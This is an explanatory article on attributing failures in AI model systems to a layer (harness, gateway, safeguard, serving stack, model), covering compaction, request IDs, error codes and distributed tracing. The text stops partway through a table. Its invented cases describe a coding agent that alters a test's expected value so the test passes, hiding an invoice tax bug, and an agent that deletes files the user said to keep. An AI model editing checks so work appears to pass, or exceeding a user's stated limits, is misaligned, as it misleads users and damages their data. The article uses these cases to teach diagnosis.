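# Diagnosing which layer caused a failure in systems built on AI models

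## The layers an answer passes through, and what it means for one to be at fault

Failure attribution in systems built on AI models means identifying which part of the system caused a bad result. It is needed because people rarely use a model directly. A language model is a set of trained weights that turn a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into probabilities for the next token. Other software provides everything else in a chatbot or coding agent, including the window where the user types, the program that opens files and runs commands, the servers that run the weights, and the provider's filters. Each of these can change the text or the action, and the user sees only the final result.

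*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research papers, practitioner reports and the author's own systems, found that many failures that look like the model's begin elsewhere. Users tend to blame the model, but a team that replaces its model when the cause was a shortened prompt pays for the replacement and still has the problem.

A layer, in what follows, is any piece of the system that can change a request or a response on its way between user and model. A coding agent, which is an application that calls a model again and again and carries out the actions the model asks for, can contain all of these:

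| Layer | What it is | What it can add, remove or rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The program the user sees | Attaches files and settings; hides or reformats messages on the screen |
| Deployer's settings | The prompt, permissions and tools chosen by the party that puts the model into a product (the deployer) | Add standing instructions; allow or forbid actions |
| Harness (also called a scaffold) | The program that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and decides when to stop | Adds tool descriptions and details of the machine; condenses old history; repeats failed calls |
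| Gateway | A proxy between an application and one or more model providers | Picks the provider; shortens prompts; retries; reuses stored answers |
| Safeguard | A classifier, rewrite or reroute that the provider applies around the model | Blocks a request, sends it to another model or weakens the answer |
| Serving stack | The software and hardware that run the weights | Converts messages to tokens, picks each output token and extracts tool calls from the output |
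| Model | The trained weights | Turns the tokens it receives into probabilities for the next one |

### From the client to the model

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works through a short session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks it in one sentence to fix a TypeError, a common Python error, in a file called main.py, but the model receives several hundred lines.

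Most of the extra text comes from the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, describes what that text contains. Codex sends base instructions written for the particular model and definitions of the tools the model may call, some of them from outside servers that the user has connected. It adds a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions in the user's configuration file, further instructions gathered from several other places, and a note naming the working directory and command shell. The sentence about the TypeError comes last. Every message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). Codex also gives the "user" role to the gathered instructions and the directory note, so a log entry with that role may not have been typed by a person.

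*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that when developers update a harness, they can change the available tools, the handling of context or the rule for stopping while the model stays the same. A user who doesn't know about the update sees only that the agent behaves differently from the day before.

The request may then pass through a gateway, which may shorten the prompt to fit the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. OpenRouter is a gateway to many companies' models, and its documentation page *Message Transforms* describes an option that removes or truncates messages in the middle of an overlong prompt until it fits. OpenRouter offers this option for uses that do not need perfect recall. An instruction from the middle of a long session can therefore disappear at the gateway while the harness's own log still contains it.

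The provider's safeguards examine the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. When one flags certain work in cybersecurity, biology or the development of frontier AI models, Anthropic's apps rerun the request on a less capable model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set one off, in principle even a comment in main.py. Developers who call the model from their own programs get no automatic switch unless they set one up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they receive a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", not an error, so a harness that looks only for errors may treat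 the refusal as an answer.

Providers can also hide a safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card, the document that describes a model's safety properties, that requests about frontier AI development would get deliberately weakened answers with no notice to the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the protests that followed and the company's decision, a day after the release, to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic had expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it takes time to make robust, whereas an invisible one can have a narrower target and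 catch few innocent requests. Hiding the safeguard helped security but made diagnosis harder, because anyone who received a weakened answer had good reason to conclude that the model was poor at the task.

The serving stack assembles the final input before the model runs. With Codex, OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order of that message, the tools and the instructions. A chat template then turns the list of messages into a single token sequence, with control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct with Zephyr-7B, which come from the same base model but expect different markers. Using the wrong markers makes either model perform drastically worse. If the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. An engineer who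 inspects the messages before the template runs would find nothing wrong.

### From the model back to the client

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The serving stack picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Sampling settings govern the choice. The best known, temperature, controls how often the stack picks a less probable token. Two identical requests can therefore produce different answers even when nothing is defective.

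In the TypeError session, the model's first output contains a request to run a command that prints main.py. This request is only text until a parser recognises it as a tool call and converts it into a structured form. Model families write their calls in different ways, such as in JSON (a common data format), as a Python list, or between special tags. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the manual of an open-source serving program, lists more than twenty parsers. Under the usual "auto" setting without strict checking, vLLM extracts the call from whatever the model wrote, so the arguments may be malformed. In the stricter modes, it restricts the model's output to the required format, so the serving stack partly determines the wording of the call. According to the manual, this guarantees that the call will parse, but not that it will be a good one.

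Next, the harness determines what to do with the call. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the model's proposals from the actions the harness executes, since one model output may lead to several actions or none. In this account, the harness also turns raw feedback into something the model can use, selects the context, controls retries and stopping, saves memory between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets. A bad command in a log of executed actions may therefore come from the model, or from the harness mistranslating a sound proposal.

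Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents and calls the model again. The model locates the problem on line 42 and proposes a patch. Codex applies it, and on the next call the model returns a command to run the tests. Codex has now called the model through the serving stack three times, and any layer in the stack could have behaved differently on each call.

The test output is long enough to push the session over the size at which Codex compacts its history, replacing it with something shorter. Usually the harness has the model write a summary and continues from that. The summary may lose the details of the failing tests, the decision about the patch or even the user's original request, and each loss leads to a different mistake. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that summarizing the full history again for every call would be too slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, summarizing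 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore carry the old summary forward, and later compactions condense it further. The complete history often stays in storage, where an investigator can read it, but the model works without it.

When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the client shows the message. A screenshot of the client can contain text that the model never received and lack text that it did. TanStack, a maker of open-source libraries for web applications, supplies a compaction component that shortens the messages sent to the provider, while the screen and the stored transcript keep all of them. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, the agent program repairs tool-call identifiers and mismatched results just before it sends a request, mostly in memory, so the saved file may not contain the repaired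 version. OpenClaw also gives the model some context that the visible chat doesn't show.

### Who runs the layers, and who holds the logs

One company may run nearly every layer. Someone who uses Codex with an OpenAI model gets the harness, the serving stack, the safeguards and the weights from OpenAI. But Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the same interface, as Bolin notes. The same harness may therefore be used with another company's model, on rented hardware, behind a third company's gateway. Tirmazi and colleagues observe that agent developers often reach models through outside hosts such as Amazon's Bedrock, and that modern agents often switch among several models.

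A failure can have a definite cause that no single party can establish, because each party can log only its own part of the system. The harness's developer can record the messages it sent but usually not the token sequence the template turned them into, while the provider can record the tokens but not what the user finally saw. Some of the evidence is also unreadable or missing by design. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that Codex stores and sends back but cannot inspect, and for customers who choose "zero data retention", OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not the data.

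### Fault, symptom and the moment of notice

A fault is a defect in a layer, and a symptom is the wrong output or action it produces. A person or an automatic check then notices the symptom, perhaps much later and in a different layer. Jarmak gives the example of a planning component that selects an obsolete interface, a coding component that implements the plan as written, and a checking component that reports a failure. The checker found the problem but didn't cause it, so the planner is the first place to look for the fault. But if the search index gave the planner outdated documentation, the fault is in an earlier layer.

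Sometimes a run fails without any check detecting it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term silent error for a run that looks normal but ends in a fluent, wrong result, with no exception or warning. In one of its cases, Codex had edited several files of a Java project when the harness compacted the history into a summary that left out the edits. The agent then drew up a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started. The user could discover the loss only by comparing the conversation with the files. Zhang and colleagues allow for such failures by scoring whether a run ended normally separately from whether it solved the task, since either can happen without the other.

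A failure may also have no single defective layer. It may come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when a particular version of one layer is combined with a particular version of another. For example, one chat template for Mistral's models raises an error unless every tool call has an identifier of exactly nine digits, and vLLM generates longer ones. The template works with software that issues nine-digit identifiers, and vLLM's identifiers work with templates that accept any length, so the failure occurs only when the two are combined. vLLM ships altered templates to work around the problem. Other interactions produce no error message, including some in the 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues collected, where a particular model response had to coincide with a particular harness reaction.

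### Cause, repair and responsibility

The question "whose fault was it?" combines three questions: where the error entered, where someone can best fix it, and who is accountable for it. An invented case shows how these can have different answers.

A firm sells a coding agent and promises customers that the agent won't change any file the user puts off limits. Partway through a long session, a user tells the agent not to touch the test files. An hour later, the user asks it to make a failing invoice test pass. By now the prompt is too long, and a gateway run by another company deletes some messages from the middle, including the one about the test files. The model proposes changing the test's expected total from 110 to 100, the amount the faulty invoice code produces. The harness makes the edit, the test passes and the user accepts the work. Two weeks later, a customer complains that the invoices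 leave out tax.

The fault was the loss of the instruction at the gateway, and the symptom was the altered test. The first person to notice anything was a customer looking at an invoice, outside the software. The best place for a repair is probably the harness, which could make off-limits files read-only. This small change would work with any gateway and any model. The gateway company could stop deleting messages, but then prompts over the limit would fail outright. The firm that sold the agent must answer to the customers, because it made the promise and chose the gateway.

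People can seem to disagree about the facts when they are answering different questions. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for guardrails in the harness where developers might attribute the failure to the model. Both can be right about the same bug, because a poor response from the model may start the failure while a check in the harness may be the easiest way to stop it.

Responsibility also depends on who had agreed to do what. Jarmak argues that a release gate is responsible for missing an obsolete interface if its stated job includes checking for them, but a checker that nobody assigned to look for them is not responsible just because it could have caught one. Investigators need to know which duties were in force at the time of the failure. Otherwise they will work backwards from the outcome and assign duties that nobody had.

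### A test for cause

The usual test for cause is counterfactual. A layer caused a failure if changing only that layer would have prevented it. Jarmak applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's run, asking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if a given step had been correct and everything before it unchanged.

In the invoice case, if the gateway had deleted a different message, the instruction would have reached the model, which would presumably have followed it, so the gateway counts as a cause. The harness is also a cause, because with the gateway unchanged, the edit would still have failed if the harness had made the test files read-only. The client is not a cause, because the edit would have been the same with a different chat window.

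The test gives two answers here because the failure needed both a missing instruction and an unprotected file, so correcting either one would have prevented it. Interactions have the same structure. For example, either a new template or shorter identifiers would fix the Mistral error. The test identifies conditions that the failure depended on but can't rank them, and more experiments of the same kind won't help. Ranking them requires other information, such as which layer departed from its documented behaviour, which repair would also prevent other failures, or who had agreed to prevent this one.

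The test can also fail to identify a defective layer when there are two. Suppose the harness had already lost the instruction in a compaction, before the gateway shortened anything. Repairing only the gateway would not restore the instruction, and if only the compaction were repaired, the gateway would delete the instruction instead. An investigator who changes one layer at a time will miss both defects, and has to change the two layers together to find them.

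Checking whether a layer is at fault by changing it requires choosing a specific replacement. A more careful model might have asked before it edited a test, and a good enough model would work around many faults in other layers, so if any improvement counts, the model is a cause of almost every failure. The comparison is more informative when the replacement is the last version that worked, or one that behaves as documented. The same caution applies to the harness, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, may do part of the task itself and so make up for a weak model.

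The other is chance. Suppose a request fails in three runs out of ten, independently each time. After a change that has no effect, a single rerun will still succeed with probability 0.7, and three reruns in a row will succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The probability of an unbroken run of successes falls below 3% only at ten reruns. For a system that samples its output, "would have prevented" has to mean "would have made less likely", and the evidence for it has to come from repeated runs. If the surviving records don't allow the comparison, Jarmak advises leaving the cause unresolved and writing down which missing observation would have settled it.

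## What request IDs and error messages show about a single call

An investigator often still needs a record of what happened on one call. Services keep these records in their logs, and the investigator can find the right one with a request ID, a label that a service gives to a single call.

Programs usually reach a provider over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. An HTTP response begins with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 429 for too many requests. The headers, a list of named values, follow the status code, and the body comes last, with the model's answer or an error message. The headers hold much of the information useful for diagnosis, but users never see them, and an application that prints only the error text discards them.

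### What the provider returns

OpenAI returns a request ID in the x-request-id header. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends logging this ID so that the support team can find the call. The openai-processing-ms header gives the time OpenAI spent on the request. If an application waited 40 seconds for a complete answer and this header reads 3,000 milliseconds, about 37 seconds passed elsewhere, perhaps in a gateway. Anthropic returns its ID in a header called request-id and repeats it in the body of an error.

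A caller that gives up before any response arrives has no response header from which to read a request ID. For this case, OpenAI lets the caller create its own ID and send it with the request as X-Client-Request-Id. Support staff can then check whether and when the request reached OpenAI. The ID must be unique and contain at most 512 ASCII characters, and the caller has to add it before anything goes wrong. A gateway may also drop the ID. LiteLLM, a gateway that organisations can run themselves, does not forward a client's headers to providers unless configured to, according to its *Request Headers*.

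The model name in a response body may not show exactly what produced the response. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* warns that the gateway often rewrites this field to match the name the client requested. If a deployer has set up an alias called my-chat-model, the body gives my-chat-model as the model, and only the headers identify the deployment that produced the response. Even a name that comes straight from the provider doesn't describe the serving stack, and the provider can change what runs under that name without announcing it. OpenAI warns that behaviour may differ between snapshots (fixed versions of a model) and advises developers to pin one.

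A configuration fingerprint would be more useful. In 2023 OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its chat responses, meant to change when the backend configuration changed. A developer can use such a value to detect a change but not to identify what changed. None of the common headers in OpenAI's overview serves this purpose. The openai-version header refers to the programming interface, and its value is a date in 2020.

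The stop reason, which some interfaces call the finish reason, can show why a call failed without any log search. OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* describes how a reasoning model can return a blank answer because it uses its whole output allowance on reasoning and has no tokens left for the reply. The status is 200 and the finish reason is "length". The fix is to raise the output limit rather than resend the same request.

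Gateways translate stop reasons too. When Anthropic returns "refusal", OpenRouter's chat interface reports "content_filter". OpenRouter describes such a refusal as the model's own output, but on the Fable models it may have come from the classifiers. Someone who reads only the label could therefore mistake a model's refusal for a classifier's, or the reverse. OpenRouter keeps the provider's original value in its record of the call, as the "native" finish reason.

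### IDs from clouds and gateways

Each additional service that handles a call may add its own ID. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, returns one in the apim-request-id header. This ID identifies the call's entry in the service's diagnostic log, though Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), a blog post on that logging, describes the log as of limited use. Azure sometimes also puts an ID in the error text, as in the message that Miller (2025) posted to a Microsoft forum in *Error 500 using Azure OpenAI Responses API*. Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud) returns two IDs, one from AWS and one from Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock, a separate AWS service, also returns an AWS request ID.

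| ID | Who creates it | Who can look it up |
|---|---|---|
| x-request-id | OpenAI | OpenAI's support staff |
| X-Client-Request-Id | The caller | The caller, in its own logs; OpenAI's support staff |
| request-id | Anthropic | Anthropic's support staff |
| x-amzn-requestid | AWS | The customer, in CloudTrail, the AWS log of calls |
| apim-request-id | Azure | The customer, in the diagnostic log |
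| x-litellm-call-id | LiteLLM | Whoever runs the gateway, in its logs, spending records and traces |
| Generation ID | OpenRouter | The customer, through OpenRouter's programming interface |

Neither OpenAI's overview nor Anthropic's page on errors specifies how long support staff can look up a request ID. A developer who waits a month to report a failure can't be sure that staff will still be able to find the request.

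The names of these fields are an unreliable guide to their contents. The X-Request-ID header has no formal specification, according to http.dev's *X-Request-Id*, and a proxy may generate the value itself. The request_id field in an Anthropic-style error is even less reliable because its contents depend on the route the call took. On LiteLLM's imitation of Anthropic's interface, the field repeats the client's ID, if the client sent one. On LiteLLM's pass-through route, an error from Anthropic keeps Anthropic's own ID. On OpenRouter's imitation, the field holds OpenRouter's generation ID, or nothing if the request failed before routing. Anthropic can do little with an ID that another company generated, so the investigator needs to know which route the call took.

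The field that should hold the request ID is sometimes blank. OpenAI's code library reads the ID from the x-request-id header, but APIYI, a company that resells access to models, puts its ID in a different header. APIYI's *Request ID troubleshooting* warns customers that the library's field will usually be empty.

### One message, two providers

In an invented case, a customer asks a shop's support assistant, "Does the warranty cover water damage?" The application sends the question to OpenRouter, requesting a model that two providers host. Provider A accepts the connection but produces nothing for 30 seconds. OpenRouter then switches to provider B, which answers in four seconds. The customer gets an answer after 34 seconds, and the application's request returns status 200.

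| ID | Created by | Who has it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message ID (msg-481) | The application | The application |
| Request ID (starts with req-) | OpenRouter | OpenRouter; the application, if it looks up the generation |
| Generation ID (starts with gen-) | OpenRouter | OpenRouter; the application, from the response |
| Provider A's ID | Provider A | Provider A; OpenRouter only if A returned it before the timeout |
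| Provider B's ID | Provider B | Provider B; OpenRouter; the application, if it looks up the generation |

The generation ID connects most of the other IDs. The application can use it to fetch a record that, according to OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*, lists the generation's attempts, including fallbacks. Each entry can give the provider's name, status code, delay and identifier for the response. Only the status is required, and it may be empty, so the entry for A may contain little more than a name and a delay of 30 seconds.

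If the application stored only msg-481, the shop can see who asked the question and what appeared on the screen, but it can't fetch the generation record. It can't tell that there were two attempts, so 34 seconds looks like a slow model. If the answer about water damage was wrong, the shop can't name the provider that produced it or give that provider an ID to search for. Searching by time would match many calls in a busy application. If provider B later discovers that one of its servers was corrupting answers that morning, it can identify the affected calls but not which of the shop's customers received the answers.

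Even with the generation ID stored, A probably logged any request it received under an ID that no one else saw. The ID that OpenRouter stores for B may also not be the one that B's support team needs. OpenRouter's sample value begins with "chatcmpl-", like the ID in the body of an OpenAI chat response, but OpenAI asks customers to quote the x-request-id header.

One user message can lead to more model calls than in this case, or to no new call. Anthropic's official libraries retry a failed call twice by default. If the library makes three calls and a gateway tries two providers for each, one message leads to six calls to providers. OpenRouter can also serve a stored answer from its cache, in which case an investigator won't find a model call at the time of the complaint. The new generation's record then gives the ID of the earlier generation that the answer came from.

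When a fallback succeeds, LiteLLM gives the number of fallbacks attempted in a response header, but nothing in the body shows that a fallback occurred. LiteLLM also copies the provider's headers into its response, adding the prefix llm_provider- to each. According to LiteLLM's *Error Reference*, the fallback count and the copied headers appear only on successful responses. When the whole fallback chain fails, the developer has to reconstruct what happened from the error message or the gateway's logs.

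### Which layer produced the error

Error provenance is the record of which layer produced an error, rather than which one passed it on. A status code doesn't identify the source, because providers, gateways and the network services in front of them all use the same codes.

| Status | When it comes from the provider | When it comes from another layer |
|---|---|---|
| 413 | – | The request is too big; Cloudflare, a network service, rejects it before it reaches Anthropic's servers |
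| 429 | The account has exceeded the provider's limit | A customer has exceeded a limit set in LiteLLM, or LiteLLM is resting every copy of the model after repeated failures |
| 502 | – | OpenRouter received an invalid or empty response, or the model is down |
| 503 | OpenAI is overloaded | OpenRouter is reporting an overloaded provider, or found no provider that meets the customer's requirements |
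| 504 | The request timed out at Anthropic | OpenRouter waited too long for the provider |
| 529 | Anthropic is overloaded | A gateway may pass the code on or change it |

A gateway can return a 429 error ("too many requests") because a provider is failing. If a provider returns several internal errors, LiteLLM stops sending it traffic for a while. If there is no alternative, the next customer gets a 429 from the gateway, even if they sent only one request.

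Providers use different status codes for overload, and gateways can change them. OpenAI's *Error codes* uses 503 for what Anthropic reports as 529. OpenRouter returns 503 when a provider is overloaded, whichever provider it is. An example in LiteLLM's *Diagnosing Errors* shows an "Overloaded" error from Anthropic with the code 500, although according to the newer *Error Reference*, LiteLLM returns the provider's own status. Gateways' codes also change over time, so an old log has to be read with the documentation from that time. In July 2026, OpenRouter's documentation listed status 400 for content that a filter or the model had declined, but by October it listed 403.

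When a chain of fallbacks fails, LiteLLM returns the status of the first failure. If the first provider fails with 500 and the second with 503, the client sees 500. The error message normally describes both failures, but a monitoring chart of status code counts will not include the second.

LiteLLM has a rule for separating its own errors from a provider's. If the message contains a name such as OpenAIException or AnthropicException, the provider rejected the request. If there is no such name, LiteLLM did. The rule is useful, but LiteLLM's documentation has exceptions in both directions. When a provider times out at the start of a streamed answer (one sent piece by piece), the client can get a 500 error with no provider's name, and someone following the rule would blame LiteLLM. In another case, LiteLLM never connects to Anthropic, but the message still contains AnthropicException. The name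 identifies the provider LiteLLM was trying to call, but doesn't prove that the provider answered.

Gateways also differ in how much they reveal about errors. For errors with status 500, OpenRouter replaces the provider's message with a generic one and omits the provider's error code, to avoid leaking details of the services behind it. Kindo forwards upstream errors word for word and uses its own format only for its own errors, according to its *Chat Completions API errors*. That makes diagnosis easier, but the client has to handle several formats. At the University of California San Diego, Triton AI's *Errors and retries* tells gateway users only that a code from 500 to 504 means the gateway or the provider failed, and asks them to log the gateway's call ID.

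If an application records errors that don't appear in OpenAI's dashboard, the requests probably never reached OpenAI, according to the company's *Troubleshooting API Errors and Latency*. The usual causes are proxies, network faults and clients that time out too early.

An error can arrive with status 200. OpenRouter sends the status as soon as a provider accepts the request, before the model has produced a token, and can't change it afterwards. If that provider and all its substitutes fail, the status remains 200 and the error appears in the body. LiteLLM warns that a client that checks only the status will record a success even if the answer broke off midway. The user sees only part of the answer and may well conclude that the model stopped early.

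### A standard field for provenance

*The Proxy-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (RFC 9209; Nottingham and Sikora, 2022) defines a general-purpose HTTP header in which each intermediary between the server and the user can describe how it handled a response. The entries run from the intermediary nearest the origin server to the one nearest the user. Each entry names an intermediary and may add an error type, the next server that intermediary contacted, and the status code it received from that server.

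A gateway that refused a request because of its own limit could attach this line to its 429 response:

`Proxy-Status: gateway.example; error=http_request_error`

The standard reserves that error type for responses that an intermediary generated, so the client would know at once that the provider had not sent the 429. A gateway that turned Anthropic's 529 into a 503 could reveal the translation:

`Proxy-Status: gateway.example; received-status=529`

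AI gateways do not appear to use the header. Neither LiteLLM's *Error Reference* nor OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging* mentions it, though both describe private fields that serve much the same purpose. LiteLLM's developers are willing to use some standards, since its management interface follows a different HTTP standard for errors. Because the fields are private, anyone writing a harness or client needs separate code for each gateway and has to revise it when that gateway changes.

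The header would have only partly solved the warranty case. It has a parameter that could identify provider B as the server that supplied the response, but no dedicated parameter for an earlier attempt that failed. It also works poorly with streaming, because an intermediary that finds an error after sending the headers can add the information at the end of the response, but other software on the route may silently discard it. Nottingham and Sikora make the header optional because it can expose a company's internal systems to attackers, and they warn that nobody verifies its contents. A gateway operator that wanted to hide its suppliers or its own mistakes could omit the header or falsify it.

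### When the call succeeds and the answer is wrong

All of this evidence is most useful when something reports an error. In the invoice case, the gateway deleted the instruction not to touch the test files, but every call still returned 200. An investigator with the right ID could find the call, but the entry would show a normal success.

OpenRouter's generation record gives the number of tokens in the prompt, so if the harness had logged a much larger number, the investigator would have reason to suspect that something had removed text. As documented, the record doesn't include the text itself. OpenRouter also has a debugging option that returns the exact request it sent to each provider it tried, which would have shown that the message was missing. But the developer has to switch it on beforehand, it works only for streamed answers, and OpenRouter advises against using it in production,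 where this failure happened.

Wrong answers therefore need a different kind of search. Anthropic's *Error reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists error messages with their remedies and deals separately with responses that "seem off without an error". With those responses, there is no message to look up and often no obvious call to start from. The answer about water damage may be wrong because of the call that wrote it or because of a document the assistant retrieved three calls earlier, and both calls have a valid ID and a status of 200.

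## Distributed tracing across model, harness and tools

Distributed tracing records how the calls in a system are connected. An investigator needs this to find out whether a wrong answer came from the last model call or from a document fetched three calls earlier. A trace is the linked record of all the work a system does for one request, and a span is one timed operation within it, such as a model call or a file search.

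*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a distributed tracing system that Google built for its own services. One web search could involve hundreds of servers, so an engineer who knew only that searches had become slow could not tell which service was responsible. Dapper attached an identifier to a request and passed that identifier from server to server, so engineers could later gather the records from every machine that had worked on the request.

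### How spans form a trace

Every span has its own ID and the ID of its trace. Every span except the root span also has the ID of its parent, which is the span that started it. Services send their spans to storage separately, and tracing software uses the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree with the root span at the top.

Programs from different makers need a common format for passing the IDs along. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one in 2020 under the name Trace Context. It defines an HTTP header called traceparent:

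`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | 4bf9…4736 (32 hexadecimal digits) | The whole trace; services pass it on unchanged |
| Parent ID | 00f0…02b7 (16 hexadecimal digits) | The span that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | 01 if the sender may have recorded the trace, 00 if not |

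If a harness sends this header to a search service, the service creates a span with a new ID, such as b7ad6b7169203331, and records 00f067aa0ba902b7 as its parent. When the service queries a database, it sends the same trace ID but puts its own span ID in the parent field. The database's span appears beneath the search span, which appears beneath the harness's. All the services that handle a request can share one trace ID, even though each company creates its own request IDs.

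### How one trace becomes two

The trace stays connected only if every program on the route passes along the traceparent header. If a proxy in front of the search service drops headers it doesn't recognise, including traceparent, the search service receives a request without a trace ID and generates a new one.

The harness's trace now contains a nine-second tool span with no child spans. A separate trace, which begins at the search service, shows that the main index timed out, so the service returned results from an old copy. Neither trace references the other, so an investigator has to match them by time or by some other value that both sides happened to record.

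Some breaks in a trace are deliberate. Trace Context lets a service at the edge of a secure network discard incoming IDs and start a new trace, because outsiders could otherwise interfere with its records. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can pass a TRACEPARENT value to every shell command it runs, so a command that produces its own spans joins the agent's trace. Non-interactive runs and agents built with Anthropic's development kit also use a TRACEPARENT value from the program that launched them, but interactive sessions ignore it.

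Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server may run on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the agent without HTTP, so there are no headers to carry the trace ID. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats and software for monitoring data, has a convention for this case. It puts the same string inside the message, in a field called _meta:

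`"_meta": {"traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}`

The MCP server can then make its span a child of the agent's. Wang (2026) cautions in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that not every MCP implementation does this. Docker's agent program does when tracing is switched on, and it links model calls, tool calls, MCP activity, hand-offs to other agents and switches between providers in a single trace, according to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*. If another company runs the MCP server, it may store the server's spans in a database that the agent's developer can't search, but the developer can still use the shared ID to ask that company about the exact spans.

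### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI

A group within OpenTelemetry has been working since 2024 on semantic conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows these conventions applied to Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. A span called invoke_agent covers the whole run, with a chat span beneath it for each model call and an execute_tool span for each tool call.

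OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define dozens of fields. These are the most useful for finding a faulty layer:

| Field | Content | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.request.model | The model the application asked for | Yes |
| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Yes |
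| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | The size of the prompt and of the answer | Yes |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | Why the model stopped | Yes |
| gen_ai.agent.version | The version of the agent | If available |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The conversation the call belongs to | If available |
| gen_ai.system_instructions, gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | The text that went in and came out | No |
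| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, gen_ai.tool.call.result | What the agent asked a tool to do, and what the tool returned | No |

If a provider reroutes a request to a weaker model and reports the substitution, the requested and returned model names differ, and an investigator can see the switch without reading the answer. Matching names are weaker evidence that no switch occurred, because a gateway may have rewritten the returned name. The recorded provider name may also differ from the provider that ran the model, according to OpenTelemetry, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format.

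Token counts can reveal that something shortened a prompt, but only if they are comparable. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that OpenAI's count of prompt tokens includes tokens read from a cache of recent prompts, while Anthropic's count of input tokens excludes them. If 50,000 tokens of a 60,000-token prompt come from the cache, OpenAI reports 60,000 and Anthropic reports 10,000. A team that plots both counts on one chart and then switches from OpenAI to Anthropic could wrongly conclude that a gateway had started deleting most of the prompt. OpenTelemetry's definition includes cached tokens, so software that follows it adds up Anthropic's separate counts of cached and uncached tokens.

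Under the conventions, one span should cover a whole model call, including automatic retries, so that the recorded time isn't shorter than the user's wait. But this means two failures followed by a success can look like one slow call. The failed attempts appear only if other software also traces the individual HTTP requests.

### A standard still in development

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions out of its main collection and into their own repository so they could develop at their own pace. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means field names can change.

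Greptime (2026) lists past changes to attribute names, including the replacement of gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. To avoid breaking existing charts, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of older tracing libraries to keep producing the old names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. Two layers of one product may therefore record the same provider under different attribute names, and a search for only one of them will miss some of the spans.

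Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that a mismatch of this kind puts zeros on a dashboard without any error message. In May 2026, Groves ranked thirteen tools by how well they followed the conventions. Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework did well. Langfuse and OpenInference converted standard fields into their own formats, so other companies' software could no longer read them. Spring AI used the right names but stored numbers as text. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, which makes it harder to time a tool or see when it failed. Many companies also write their own tracing code, which in Groves's experience ranges from perfect to badly wrong.

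A framework's steps don't appear in a trace until someone adds tracing to it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the engineering time this takes for each new framework as substantial, and the project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work.

### A run that loses an instruction

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent on 10 June, "Delete the log files more than a month old, but keep everything from March." The agent lists the files. The list is so long that the harness prompts the model to summarise the history and continues from the summary. The agent then deletes the March files along with the rest.

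| Span | Seconds | Tokens in → out | What content capture adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invoke_agent | 0–49 | | |
| B: chat | 0–3 | 2,900 → 45 | The input contains the instruction about March |
| C: execute_tool list_files | 3–6 | | The result lists 3,000 files |
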